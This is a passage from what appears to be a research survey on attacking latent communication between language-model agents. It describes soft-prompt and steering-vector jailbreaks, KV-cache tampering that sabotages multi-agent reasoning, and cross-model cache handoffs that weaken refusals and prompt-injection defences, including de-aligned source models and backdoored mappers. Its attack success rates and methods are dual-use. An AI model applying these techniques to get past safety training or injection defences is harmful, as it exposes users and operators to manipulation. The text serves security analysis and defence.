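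The Llama 2 comparison is not quite fair to the text attack. Schwinn and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any reply during the optimization complied with the request. In one comparison, the success rate was 68.5% when they counted only the reply produced when the agreeing opening first appeared. They also identified compliance by the absence of phrases such as "Sorry" and did not check whether the answers were correct. Their attack's speed advantage is harder to dispute. It needed about nine steps per request and was, by their account, four orders of magnitude faster than comparable text attacks.

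An attacker who tampers with a handoff may not know what the user will ask. Schwinn and colleagues therefore also optimized a single soft prompt on a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest. It succeeded on 93.6% of them after 90 steps. Fine-tuning the model for 50 steps to remove its refusals achieved 88.8%. So a soft prompt prepared in advance can work about as well as changing the weights, and people could share it like any other file that comes with a downloadable model.

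The 2024 paper also tried to recover facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten. Its main test used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the altered one answered 3.6%. With the best soft prompt, the altered model answered 30.9% correctly.

Most of this apparently near-complete recovery didn't require vectors. The attack got credit if any one of many replies contained the answer, while the original model had one try per question. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each question without attacking the model, they recovered 27.8%, about two questions fewer than with the attack. The attack made more difference in a second test, on facts about invented people, where it raised a score for overlap with the correct answer from below 0.3 with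 ordinary prompts to about 0.5.

A soft prompt found on one model does not carry over directly to another, because each model has its own embedding space. This puts vector attacks at a disadvantage to text attacks, which sometimes do carry over. GCG became well known partly because strings found on small open models also worked on large closed ones. The disadvantage disappears if the coordinator runs on a public model, because an attacker can find the soft prompt on that same model.

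### What a vector cannot do to a fixed model

A little algebra shows one limit on what an inserted vector can do. Take a single attention layer and a single query $q$. The layer gives each position $j$ a score $s_j = \exp(q \cdot k_j)$, leaving out a scaling factor, and outputs the average $o$ of the values, weighted by these scores. If the attacker inserts one more position with key $k_*$ and value $v_*$, the output becomes

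$$o' = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\, v_*, \qquad \alpha = \frac{s_*}{s_* + \sum_j s_j}$$

The attacker can choose what to add and can make $\alpha$ large enough to outweigh everything else. But the scores of the honest positions keep the same proportions to each other, so within this layer the attacker can't make the coordinator attend less to the contract's price and more to its delivery date. This limit weakens in deeper layers, which compute their queries and keys from hidden states that the attacker has already changed.

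*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer with fixed weights fit certain datasets, even though the model could learn them through fine-tuning. The proof uses two examples that share a token, and no soft prompt can make the model produce the required outputs for that token in both.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use Bayesian statistics to reach a similar conclusion. In their account, a prompt is evidence about which of its training tasks the model is facing. If the target task is too different from the training tasks, even the best prompt fails, and only changing the weights helps.

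Together these results suggest that a hostile vector can bring out abilities a model already has but can't readily add new ones. This limit does little to protect the company, because its coordinator can already recommend any supplier. Similarly, Llama 2 already knew how to answer the harmful requests, and Schwinn and colleagues only had to stop it refusing.

If a model always picks the most likely token, a one-token text prompt can produce at most one reply for each token in the vocabulary, or 151,669 replies for Qwen3-4B. A single vector can produce far more, as the experiments with random words show. A text attacker can get around this limit by writing a longer message, such as one that contains the desired reply and asks the model to repeat it.

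Yu and colleagues prove that longer text prompts don't remove every limit. For some sets of questions, any transformer with fixed weights has a set of answers that no text prompt of reasonable length can make it give with high probability. Earlier papers had proved that soft prompts are "complete", meaning they can make a transformer memorize any finite dataset. But Yu and colleagues caution that the settings are quite different. The soft-prompt proofs allow changes to the embedding layer, and other completeness proofs rely on specially constructed transformers. We therefore can't conclude from these proofs how much more a vector can get out of a particular chat model than a long enough text can.

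### Can text produce the same internal state?

Steering vectors act directly on a model's hidden states, whereas the attacks above act on its input. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no text prompt can put a model into the same state as steering does.

Prompts are sequences of tokens, so there are at most countably many, and each produces one hidden state at a given layer and position. These states are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a random vector to one has zero probability of exactly producing another prompt's state.

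Researchers usually compute a steering vector from the model itself, as the difference between its average hidden states on two sets of prompts, so real steering vectors are not random. Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to such vectors. They also consider a vector chosen to make the steered state match the state from another prompt. The two states can match at one position, but they almost surely differ at the next.

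Researchers looked for prompts that would reproduce steered hidden states in three small models with up to about a billion parameters. One method recovers a prompt from its hidden states by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. It worked on normal states but failed on steered ones at the first token. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to that prompt as if it had not been steered.

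The theorem only rules out exact matches, which limits its relevance to security. It would hold even for steering too weak to change a word of the output. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed states that are close but not identical. The proof also assumes unlimited numerical precision, though they found no matches in a compressed 4-bit model either.

Their own experiments show that different hidden states can produce similar behaviour. They gave Llama-3.2-1B up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, followed by a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it does under steering, but its hidden states had moved further away from the steered ones.

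They also tried to reproduce the steered replies with soft prompts of up to 15 vectors, and failed. The failure more likely reflects a weak search than a limit of soft prompts, since Kuratov and colleagues got 512 tokens of text out of one vector with a Llama model of the same size. A failed search for a text prompt may likewise mean only that the search missed one that works.

A vector that no text could produce does not prove that someone has attacked the channel. A CIPHER agent working normally also sends such a vector when it blends the embeddings of "6" and "9".

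### Do vectors only save time?

One possible objection is that text attacks already get models to do all these things, and vectors only do it faster. Mishra and colleagues test this most directly. They ran 572 harmful requests on seven models and compared steering with a simple text attack that fixes how the model's reply begins.

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
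| Gemma-3-270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The measure is crude because it counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which may explain why some models seem to comply half the time even when nobody attacks them. The text attack also needs control over the start of the model's reply, which a supplier who edits a web page doesn't have.

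The objection mostly holds for the first six models. Text did nearly as well as steering on five of them, and a better text attack might have matched steering on the other, Gemma-3-1B. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues also support the objection, since they broke most published defences using text alone.

Speed still matters, because an attacker can repeat an attack that takes nine steps instead of tens of thousands for every request, and run it again whenever the company changes its prompt. Text defences often work by making attacks require a lot of computation. A company that judged its safety by the computation a text attack needs would greatly overestimate how long it could resist a vector attack.

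Vectors seem to add more than speed against the last model in the table. Its developers had trained it against perturbed activations, which stopped the text attack completely, but steering still succeeded on 91% of requests. This is one model and one simple text attack, so other text might still work. But the result does show that a model's resistance to a text attack can be a poor guide to how well it resists someone who writes to its internal states.

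How useful vectors are to the supplier in the example therefore depends on how well the coordinator resists text attacks. If the coordinator follows instructions hidden in web pages, the supplier can get the recommendation with a sentence and has little reason to use vectors. If the company has trained the coordinator to resist injections as well as the SecPO model, which resisted more than nine in ten text attacks, vectors might still work. Mishra and colleagues' result makes that plausible, although they tested jailbreaks, not injections.

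## What happens when an attacker alters the state passed between copies of one model?

Two studies from 2026 attacked working multi-agent systems whose agents were copies of one model, and counted how many questions the systems then got wrong. Wang and colleagues added a steering vector either to an agent's own hidden state or to the KV cache it passed to the next agent. Brito and Baquero corrupted part of one specialist's cache and left that specialist's visible statement unchanged.

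### Turning a text attack into a vector

Wang and colleagues used LatentMAS with four copies of Qwen3-4B: a planner that outlines a solution, a critic that comments on it, a refiner that improves it and a judger that writes the answer. Without an attack, the system's accuracy was 0.870 on 300 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems.

To get their steering vectors, they first ran an ordinary text attack. A hostile role prompt told one agent to defend a wrong answer, always 0 for the maths problems, as its own opinion. They kept the set $S$ of problems that the system solved without this prompt and failed with it. For each problem $i$ in $S$, they recorded the system's state at the same place in both runs, $z_i^{+}$ from the clean one and $z_i^{-}$ from the attacked one. The simplest vector is the average difference:

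$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left(z_i^{-} - z_i^{+}\right)$$

The attack adds a multiple of this vector to a run in which no agent has read anything hostile:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha d$$

Here $z$ is an agent's hidden state at one layer, or the keys, values, or both in one layer of a handoff. The strength $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to 8.

They also derived vectors in two other ways. One, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the differences vary most from problem to problem. The other, RePS, trains the vector until the attacked run's wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. RePS did the most damage, but it needs gradients, so only a white-box attacker could use it. Most of the detailed results are for PCA.

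In one problem, such a vector reproduced the mistake that a text attack had caused. Two aquariums have the same number of fish. One has 4 snails, the other has 32, and the difference in snails is twice the total number of fish. The clean system correctly answered 7 fish per aquarium. Under the text attack, it treated the difference as twice the number of fish in one aquarium and answered 14, although the hostile prompt contained an instruction to answer 0. When the researchers added the vector to a clean run, the system misread the problem in the same way and again answered 14.

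Wang and colleagues picked this example by hand, and their overall figures give weaker support for the idea that the vector reproduces the text attack. A vector in the planner's handoff made the system fail on 92 problems it had previously solved. The text attack had also made it fail on 76 of these (83%), but 92 problems chosen at random would have overlapped by about 66%.

### Are handoffs more exposed than hidden states?

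The table gives the system's accuracy on GSM8K under the strongest PCA attack at each place.

| Agent attacked | Its own hidden state | Keys it sends | Values it sends | Keys and values it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.863 | 0.434 |
| Critic | 0.867 | 0.655 | 0.885 | 0.487 |
| Refiner | 0.873 | 0.611 | 0.885 | 0.496 |

Changing the keys and values in a single layer of a single handoff cut accuracy to about half, whichever agent sent it. Changing an agent's own hidden state mattered only for the planner. Wang and colleagues conclude that the handoffs are the more exposed part of a latent system. In a text version of the same system, by contrast, a hostile role prompt did more harm than hostile text inserted into a message. They suggest this is because a role prompt influences everything the agent does, whereas later agents can correct a bad message.

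The most likely reason for the difference is that the next agent computes directly from the cache it inherits. The altered entries also stay in the cache because, as *KVMARK* points out, later agents add to it without overwriting it. Another possible reason is that when one agent's hidden state is damaged, the other agents may make up for it. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* found that the agents in a four-agent latent system hold largely the same information, though it did not test any attacks.

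The conclusion holds only for attacks that leave the output looking normal. Wang and colleagues excluded any setting in which more than 2% of the maths answers were missing or more than 2% were visibly broken. This rule is sensible for studying quiet attacks, but it leaves out evidence of how fragile the hidden states are. When they attacked the planner's hidden state one layer at a time, accuracy fell by almost half or more at 32 of 35 layers. Most of those settings were presumably excluded because they broke the output, since the table would otherwise show a figure much lower than 0.693. An attacker who only wants the system to fail, and doesn't mind the company noticing, could use either route.

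### How far to trust the headline figures

The accuracies in the table are the lowest that the researchers found among the valid settings. They tried every layer at one strength, kept the most damaging layer, then tried eight strengths there. The median PCA setting did much less harm:

| What the attacker alters | Strongest valid setting | Median setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.693 | 0.894 |
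| Keys | 0.611 | 0.796 |
| Values | 0.863 | 0.903 |
| Keys and values | 0.434 | 0.810 |

An attacker who guessed the layer and the strength would therefore usually do only moderate damage, and altering both keys and values would be no better than altering the keys alone. But an attacker who can save states from earlier runs can probably also search for the best settings in advance. With the same vectors, layers and strengths, the handoff attacks kept 92% of their effect on 113 new problems that weren't used to find those settings.

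Two of the medians are higher than the clean accuracy of 0.870, probably because the clean and attacked figures come from different sets of problems. The clean figure is 261 out of 300. Most of the handoff figures are impossible scores on 300 problems but fit 113 exactly. For example, 0.434 is 49 out of 113. *KVMARK* reports a clean accuracy of 92.0% for the same model and framework on 500 GSM8K problems. If the right baseline is close to that, the published drops are slightly too small, and the strongest handoff attack lowered accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points instead of 44.

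Comparing the attack with random vectors avoids most of this problem. Wang and colleagues added random vectors of the same size as the extracted ones, at the same place and strength. Over 36 settings, accuracy averaged 0.906 with random vectors and 0.779 with extracted ones. The gap was widest for keys and values together, at 0.873 against 0.620. They also extracted vectors from the ordinary variation between clean runs, and from the difference between clean runs that succeeded and those that failed. Accuracy with these vectors was between 0.86 and 0.94. So the damage depends on the vector's direction, and the direction extracted from the text attack was harmful.

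Random vectors were not always safe. In one setting, three of them gave an average accuracy of 0.605 with a standard deviation of 0.464, so at least one must have made nearly every answer wrong. The size of the change also matters. *KVMARK* tested random noise scaled to the values in the cache, and even noise half the size of those values left accuracy at 2.6% or less.

### Keys, values and strength

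Wang and colleagues found that altering the values alone had very little effect, and their main table supports this. However, two of their tables conflict on what appear to be identical settings. When the critic's values are altered at layer 13 with strength 6, one table reports an accuracy of 0.885, while another reports a drop that would leave it at about 0.29.

*KVMARK* repeated the average-difference attack on a four-agent LatentMAS system, using 500 problems. The caches also contained a watermark, a faint secret pattern meant to reveal tampering. The watermark made no real difference to accuracy.

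| Strength | Accuracy, keys and values altered | Accuracy, values altered |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 91.8% | Not reported |
| 1 | 86.8% | Not reported |
| 2 | 1.4% | Not reported |
| 4 | 1.0% | 74.2% |
| 8 | Not reported | 43.2% |

Altering values alone can do harm if the attack is strong enough, but it takes much more strength than altering both keys and values. The system also fails suddenly as the attack gets stronger. Wang and colleagues saw a threshold too. At layer 14 of the planner's handoff, their attack on keys and values reduced accuracy by 3 percentage points at strength 3 and to zero at strength 8. An attacker who wants wrong but believable answers has to stay within a fairly narrow range of strengths.

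### Other models and tasks

The attack also worked on larger models. Attacking the most vulnerable handoff reduced accuracy from 0.883 to 0.611 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.805 to 0.549 with Llama-3.1-8B. In a system based on CIPHER, where agents send blended embeddings instead of caches, an altered message from the planner reduced accuracy from 0.956 to 0.664. Altered messages from the critic and the refiner reduced it by only 3 and 7 points, respectively.

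Which handoffs mattered depended on how the agents were arranged. When the planner, critic and refiner each reported directly to the judger, attacking the planner's handoff had almost no effect, but attacking the critic's cut accuracy from 0.813 to 0.416, and attacking the refiner's cut it to 0.389. The planner's handoff may matter more in a chain because every later agent inherits what the planner sends.

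Vectors extracted from one task sometimes reduced accuracy on another. A vector extracted from the planner's handoff on maths problems cut accuracy on science questions from 0.910 to 0.416 and on programming problems from 0.604 to 0.128. Vectors extracted from programming problems had little effect on maths accuracy. The maths vector can't work only by suggesting that the answer is 0, because 0 makes no sense as a computer program. It probably interferes with reasoning in general, which would also explain why the overlap with the text attack was modest.

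For the company choosing a supplier, this makes the attack more useful for sabotage than for fraud. Wang and colleagues measured only wrong answers, and did not try to extract secrets, get past refusals or make agents misuse tools. Their attacker also needs extensive access to both saved states and the running system. Even then, the attacker may not get the specific wrong answer it wanted, as the fish problem shows.

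### A visible message and a hidden cache

Brito and Baquero's system looks more like the supplier example because its specialists hold different evidence. They adapted 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark in which no single agent has all the evidence. They gave each hidden piece of evidence to exactly one specialist, with about four specialists per question. A specialist reads the question and its own evidence, runs for five steps without producing text, and then sends its visible statement and its full KV cache.

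The coordinator, a copy of Qwen3-4B like the specialists, answers from the caches in the latent version and from the visible statements in the text version. Without an attack, the latent version matched the correct answer exactly on 22 of 65 questions (33.8%), and the text version on 15 (23.1%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −1.5 to +23.1 percentage points, so 65 questions are too few to rule out zero gain. On F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, the gain was 0.118, with an interval that just excludes zero.

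The evidence is much stronger on the 7,405 questions adapted from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. Exact matches on these questions rose from 24.4% to 45.0%. Some of the gain may come from the amount of information sent rather than its form, since the cache covers all the evidence a specialist has read and the visible statement only summarizes it. The text version might do better if its specialists could write longer statements.

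### Four attacks by one specialist

In each question, Brito and Baquero then compromised one specialist in one of four ways:

- **Targeted falsehood:** The specialist receives instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer.
- **Random replacement:** Random numbers replace the keys and values from the specialist's five textless steps.
- **Eightfold scaling:** The attacker multiplies those keys and values by eight.
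- **Sign flip:** The attacker multiplies them by −1.

The last three attacks leave the rest of the cache unchanged, including everything the specialist computed from its evidence. The visible statement doesn't change either. For each attack, Brito and Baquero also ran a text version with the same number of compromised specialists.

| Attack | Exact match, latent system | Correct answers lost, out of 21 | Exact match, text system |
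|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.323 | | 0.231 |
| Targeted falsehood | 0.231 | 9 | 0.323 |
| Random replacement | 0.000 | 21 | 0.292 |
| Eightfold scaling | 0.000 | 21 | 0.308 |
| Sign flip | 0.354 | 2 | 0.277 |

The latent baseline is one question lower here than in the clean run above because it comes from the same runs as the attacks.

The targeted falsehood needs no access to the cache. It is the only one of the four attacks aimed at a particular answer, and the coordinator gave that answer to 27 of the 65 questions. The attack may not have caused all 27, because the coordinator got 44 questions wrong even without it. Accuracy fell only slightly, and the confidence interval for the change, from −20.0 to +1.5 percentage points, includes zero.

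A smaller test on 16 questions gives better evidence that the lie had an effect. Brito and Baquero ran the coordinator with every possible combination of specialists and calculated how much each specialist contributed to the outcome. On average, including the lying specialist raised the chance of the attacker's answer by about 30 percentage points.

Random replacement and eightfold scaling were far more destructive. Changing five of the about 1,900 positions in a question's cache was enough to lose every correct answer. The larger Qwen3-8B did somewhat better under random replacement, where its exact-match score fell from 0.415 to 0.200, but it also scored zero after eightfold scaling.

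### Why flipping the sign does nothing

Replacing a message with noise is fatal while reversing it is harmless, mainly because of the size of the keys. As in the last section, a position's share of attention is proportional to its score, $\exp(q \cdot k)$.

Suppose the query and the key give $q \cdot k = 2$ at every one of 1,900 positions. Each position then has a score of about 7.4, and the total is about 14,000. The attacker changes one key:

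| Change to one key | $q \cdot k$ | Score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7.4 | 0.05% |
| Multiplied by 8 | 16 | 8,900,000 | 99.8% |
| Multiplied by −1 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.001% |

After eightfold scaling, nearly everything the layer passes on comes from the corrupted position, whose value is also eight times too large. After a sign flip, the coordinator gives the position almost no weight. In real attention, $q \cdot k$ varies between positions and is often negative, so a flip raises some scores, but never beyond the range that a key of ordinary size can produce.

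Random replacement, like eightfold scaling, did damage because it made the keys too large. In all 65 questions, the random keys were more than 1.25 times as large as was typical for the other specialists. When Brito and Baquero drew random directions but kept the keys at an ordinary size, exact match was 0.354, no worse than without an attack, so the randomness itself did no visible harm. Not every attack depends on size, since a white-box attacker can find damaging vectors of ordinary size.

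The sign flip also could do little damage, because the evidence remained in the unaltered part of the specialist's cache and the coordinator could mostly manage without that specialist. When Brito and Baquero removed the specialist's whole cache, exact match was 0.338, one question better than the baseline. The sign flip is therefore weak evidence of how the coordinator would handle a reversed message that it needed.

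### Comparing the text and latent attacks

The results in the table don't establish that text is safe. The worst attacks reduce the latent system's score to zero, while every attacked text score is higher than the text system's clean score of 0.231. A hostile specialist shouldn't make a system more accurate, so either the scores vary too much over 65 questions to show the effect, or the text attacks were too weak to have one. The success of the Agent-in-the-Middle attack suggests that text is vulnerable too.

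Attackers also have different powers in the two systems. An attacker needs write access to the vectors to multiply a cache by eight, and a sentence can't be multiplied this way. Brito and Baquero describe their text versions as analogues that match the number of compromised specialists or the prominence of the message, and they say the two systems expose different things to an attacker. Wang and colleagues compare places to attack within the text system and within the latent one, but they don't rank the two systems against each other.

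Only the targeted falsehood attack uses the same attacker, a specialist instructed to lie, in both channels. Under this attack, the latent system answered 15 questions correctly and the text system answered 21, although the latent system had scored higher without an attack. A lie may mislead the coordinator more when it receives the specialist's whole cache instead of a short statement. A difference of six questions is too small to tell, and Brito and Baquero did not repeat this attack on the much larger HotPotQA set.

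Text and cache channels differ most clearly under crude sabotage. If one specialist sends a page of gibberish, the coordinator can still use what the others wrote. But oversized keys in one specialist's cache take over the coordinator's attention and crowd out the honest specialists. A competitor with write access to one cache could therefore ruin the company's analysis without gradients or any knowledge of the question. These methods would be of little use to a supplier trying to win the contract. For that purpose, the best-supported attack in either study is still a specialist that argues for the wrong answer, which doesn't require altering any vectors.

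## Do safety training and injection defences hold when another model has read the input?

The agents in the last section were copies of one model, so the specialist that read a web page had the same training as the coordinator. To save money, a company might instead give the reading to a small model and keep a larger one as coordinator, trained to refuse harmful requests and ignore injected instructions. But if the specialist sends its KV cache through a mapper, the coordinator answers from the smaller model's reading of the page.

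Baser and colleagues tested whether safety training and injection defences hold after this kind of handoff, using a set of attacks they named CHASM (Cross-Model Handoff Attacks in Latent-Space Agent Communication). Most of the attacks need no gradients and no access to the cache, and some need only text that anyone could type or publish.

### What the target model skips

In these tests, a source model reads the prompt and a target model answers from the translated cache. The target itself processes only the last token of the prompt, whereas in native inference it would compute its own keys and values for the whole prompt.

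Builders accept this because it is fast and usually loses little accuracy. Heo and colleagues found their ridge mapper to be 2.7 to 25 times as fast as rereading the text. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) introduced SwaT, a mapper that also works between model families. In tests on ten pairs of models and 17 benchmarks, even the worst pair's target kept on average more than 90% of the score it got when it read the documents itself. Builders also have many occasions to use a mapper, because routers already send each turn of a conversation to a cheaper or a stronger model (*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, 2026).

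A mapper learns to reproduce the target's cache on sample text, and its training does not reward preserving refusals. The same is true of the mapper from *CacheBridge* (2026), which Baser and colleagues also tested. A mapper's fit poorly predicts even ordinary accuracy. Over 12 tests, Heo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.20 between the variance a mapper explained and the accuracy the target kept. It mattered more which directions in the cache contained the errors, because some hardly affect the target's attention. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) reports pairs of models where the more similar cache was less usable. *CacheLink* (2026) therefore adds a correction trained on the target's behaviour, and it consistently outperformed ridge regression on seven datasets.

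Baser and colleagues used three pairs of open models, with the smaller model in each pair as the source: Qwen3 (14 billion parameters to 32 billion), Llama 3 (3 billion to 8 billion) and Ministral 3 (8 billion to 14 billion). They tried four types of mapper on each pair: the ridge mapper, a small neural network (MLP), CacheBridge and SwaT. They fitted each mapper once on web text and once on chat conversations, giving 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 settings.

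### Refusals after a handoff

The main jailbreak tests used 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and a classifier judged whether each answer complied. The table gives each target's native compliance rate and the change in percentage points after a handoff.

| | Qwen3 | Llama 3 | Ministral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native inference | 18.8% | 30.0% | 25.0% |
| Plain requests, range over eight mappers | −7.5 to +12.5 | −15.8 to +16.7 | +2.5 to +24.6 |
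| Published jailbreak templates, largest rise | +57.2 | +69.2 | +52.8 |
| Repeated model switching, largest rise | +20.8 | +29.2 | +38.8 |
| De-aligned source, range over eight mappers | +33.3 to +42.5 | +16.3 to +40.0 | +23.8 to +45.4 |

Harmful answers rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings, even though both models had safety training and the user made plain requests without attacking the system. In the worst setting, Ministral with a SwaT mapper fitted on chat, the target complied with about 119 of the 240 requests instead of 60.

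The translation itself must weaken refusals in at least some settings, because in seven of the 13 the compliance rate after the handoff was significantly higher than the source's own. The target was therefore not just inheriting a smaller model's tendency to refuse less often. The sources' own compliance rates, from 23.3% to 28.8%, were also close to those of the targets, and the Llama source complied less often than its target.

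Four of the eight Llama mappers made the target significantly safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. Only two of these improvements also held when the target sampled its answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token. A company that installs a mapper can't tell in advance which way refusals will shift, so it has to test its own pair of models.

### Templates and repeated switching

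Jailbreak templates wrap a harmful request in standard text, such as a role-playing game, and many are public. Baser and colleagues applied ten of them to 159 of the requests and compared the results with the same templates in native inference, so the rises in the table are in addition to the template's own effect. Of the 240 comparisons (ten templates in 24 settings), 93 showed a significant rise, or 79 after correcting for the number of templates tried. With the web-text ridge mapper on Qwen, the figure for the role-play template rose from 26.4% to 54.7%. An attacker using these templates only types text and doesn't need to know that a handoff takes place.

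Mappers fitted on chat usually let more of these attacks through than mappers fitted on web text, with larger template gains in 10 of 12 comparisons. To check whether the chat mappers were simply more powerful, Baser and colleagues gave both kinds of ridge mapper the same number of source layers. Role-play on Qwen still rose from 49.7% to 74.8%. This is a problem for builders because chat is the natural sample to use for a system that handles chats.

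Some systems also let a user switch models mid-conversation. Baser and colleagues translated the cache back and forth between the two models up to six times before the target responded to a plain harmful request. Harmful answers rose significantly in 16 of the 24 settings. On Qwen and Llama, they did not rise significantly when the mappers were fitted on web text, with one exception.

Repeated translation also makes the target model less capable, which limits what a jailbreaker can gain. After six translations, every chain of models had lost at least 28 percentage points on GSM8K, and 16 of the 24 chains solved no more than a tenth of the problems. The danger is probably greatest at two or three switches, when the model refuses less often but can still have much of its ability. On Qwen with the chat ridge mapper, harmful answers roughly doubled over two to five switches, while accuracy on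 MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed between 66% and 74%. However, MMLU accuracy can stay high even when the model has lost other abilities. With CacheBridge on Qwen, it was still 71.2% after three translations, while GSM8K accuracy had fallen from about 91% to 8%.

No model wrote anything between switches in these tests. In a real conversation, each model would write text before the next switch, which might restore some of the refusals or cause more errors.

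### A source that never refuses

The only zero-shot attack to succeed in all 24 settings replaces the source with a de-aligned model and leaves the mapper and target unchanged. The attacker then sends plain harmful requests. Public sites offer de-aligned copies of many open models, and a company might install one without realizing it, or rely on an outside server that runs one.

On StrongREJECT, a second set of 313 requests, the target models complied with 0.3% to 2.2% on their own. Handoffs from a de-aligned source model raised this rate by 16 to 65 percentage points. One de-aligned version of Qwen3-14B answered 187 HarmBench requests that Qwen3-32B refused on its own. After a handoff from that model, Qwen3-32B answered 123 of them.

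The attack matters more when the target is much more capable than the de-aligned source, or can use tools that the source can't. If the source is a small model whose answers are nearly as good as the target's, an attacker has less reason to involve the target, because they could put the questions to the source directly. A company would struggle to notice the swap from ordinary tests, since Qwen3-32B still scored 69.4% on MMLU and 76.8% on GSM8K with the de-aligned source.

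Baser and colleagues also measured how the swap affects the target's internal state. Models tend to represent a request they will refuse along a particular direction in activation space. They scaled positions along this direction so that a target's hidden state averaged 1 on a set of harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The targets scored about 0.7 when they read HarmBench requests themselves. When a de-aligned source read the requests instead, the targets scored 0.20 to 0.41, which is closer to their score on harmless prompts.

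The pattern also held in most tests of other model pairings. With a de-aligned larger model as the source and a safety-trained smaller one as the target, the attack again succeeded in all 24 settings. When the source and target came from different model families, where only SwaT works, plain harmful requests succeeded significantly more often with four of six mappers. The white-box attacker, who optimized text through the source, the mapper and the target, succeeded 92.5% of the time in one Llama setting, compared with 37.5% for the same method against the target alone. A backdoored mapper can behave normally in routine checks and weaken refusals only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

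### A planted instruction

Prompt injection is the greater worry for the company choosing a supplier, because the user is honest, the company chose the models, and the attacker is a supplier who can only edit a web page.

The injection tests targeted Meta-SecAlign-8B, the hardened version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its training works well against simple attacks when the model reads the data itself. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) found that two models carried out about half of the embedded instructions without SecAlign and 0.7% with it.

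In the handoff, the coordinator sends the task as text to a specialist, Llama-3.2-3B, which has no injection defence. The specialist reads the task and the untrusted content, which is correctly marked as data, and returns its cache through one of the eight Llama mappers.

The main benchmark has 208 samples from AlpacaFarm, each with an ordinary instruction and some data to apply it to. Baser and colleagues planted an instruction to print a certain word. They tried eight variants on each sample, differing in wording, position and the use of fake delimiters, for a total of 1,664 attempts. An attempt counted as successful if the answer began with that word. They also used 3,000 items from TaskTracker, where a paragraph contains a question or coding request unrelated to what the user asked.

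The table compares Meta-SecAlign-8B with the undefended Llama-3.1-8B on each path.

| How the content reaches the answering model | AlpacaFarm, Meta-SecAlign | AlpacaFarm, undefended | TaskTracker, Meta-SecAlign | TaskTracker, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the content itself | 0.4% | 34.7% | 2.1% | 24.8% |
| Ridge, web text | 29.7% | 41.6% | 12.4% | 20.6% |
| Ridge, chat | 28.1% | 38.8% | 14.6% | 25.1% |
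| CacheBridge, web text | 26.2% | 40.4% | 6.8% | 11.8% |
| CacheBridge, chat | 12.5% | 25.4% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| MLP, web text | 27.3% | 45.2% | 8.7% | 19.2% |
| MLP, chat | 1.9% | 3.2% | 20.1% | 31.5% |
| SwaT, web text | 29.1% | 45.2% | 6.7% | 17.2% |
| SwaT, chat | 44.2% | 54.0% | 17.6% | 26.4% |

When it read the input itself, Meta-SecAlign-8B followed about 7 of the 1,664 AlpacaFarm injections. After a handoff from another model, it followed about 735 with the worst mapper and between 436 and 494 with the four web-text mappers. On TaskTracker, the handoff raised the number from about 63 of 3,000 to between 201 and 603.

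The one low AlpacaFarm figure, 1.9%, is misleading because, with that mapper, the target refused the whole request on roughly half or more of the prompts in one group of attacks, so the user didn't get an answer either. The same mapper gave the highest rate on TaskTracker.

The 44.2% slightly overstates the loss of the defence, because the same mapper also raised the share of injections the undefended model followed, from 34.7% to 54.0%. Comparing the two models on the same path corrects for this. Meta-SecAlign-8B followed fewer injections than the undefended model on every path, so some protection survives. But when the model reads the input itself, its training prevents 99% of the AlpacaFarm injections that the undefended model would follow, and after a handoff it prevents only 18% to 51%.

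These were simple attacks, and the native figure of 0.4% does not show that the model can withstand adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues. In these tests, the handoff let simple attacks succeed without the skill and effort of an adaptive attack. A supplier who copies a well-known injection from the internet would fail against a Meta-SecAlign coordinator that reads the page itself, but could well succeed against one that receives the specialist's cache. Still, getting a model to print a word is easier than getting it to change a recommendation, and none of the tests involved a decision that combined evidence from several agents.

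### The control without a mapper

In the handoff, the reader is smaller and has no injection defence, and the mapper makes errors. To separate these effects, Baser and colleagues ran a control without a mapper. Meta-SecAlign-8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, so its cache has the same format and it can continue directly from the undefended model's cache. The table gives the AlpacaFarm results by which model reads and which one answers.

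| | Undefended model reads | Meta-SecAlign-8B reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended model answers** | 34.7% (about 577) | Not reported |
| **Meta-SecAlign-8B answers** | 31.9% (about 531) | 0.4% (about 7) |

In the bottom row, the defended model writes the answer in both cells, and the attack success rate depends almost entirely on which model computed the cache. The full defence lowers the rate by 34.3 percentage points. When the undefended model reads the prompt and the defended model writes the answer, the rate falls by only 2.8 points, about a twelfth as much.

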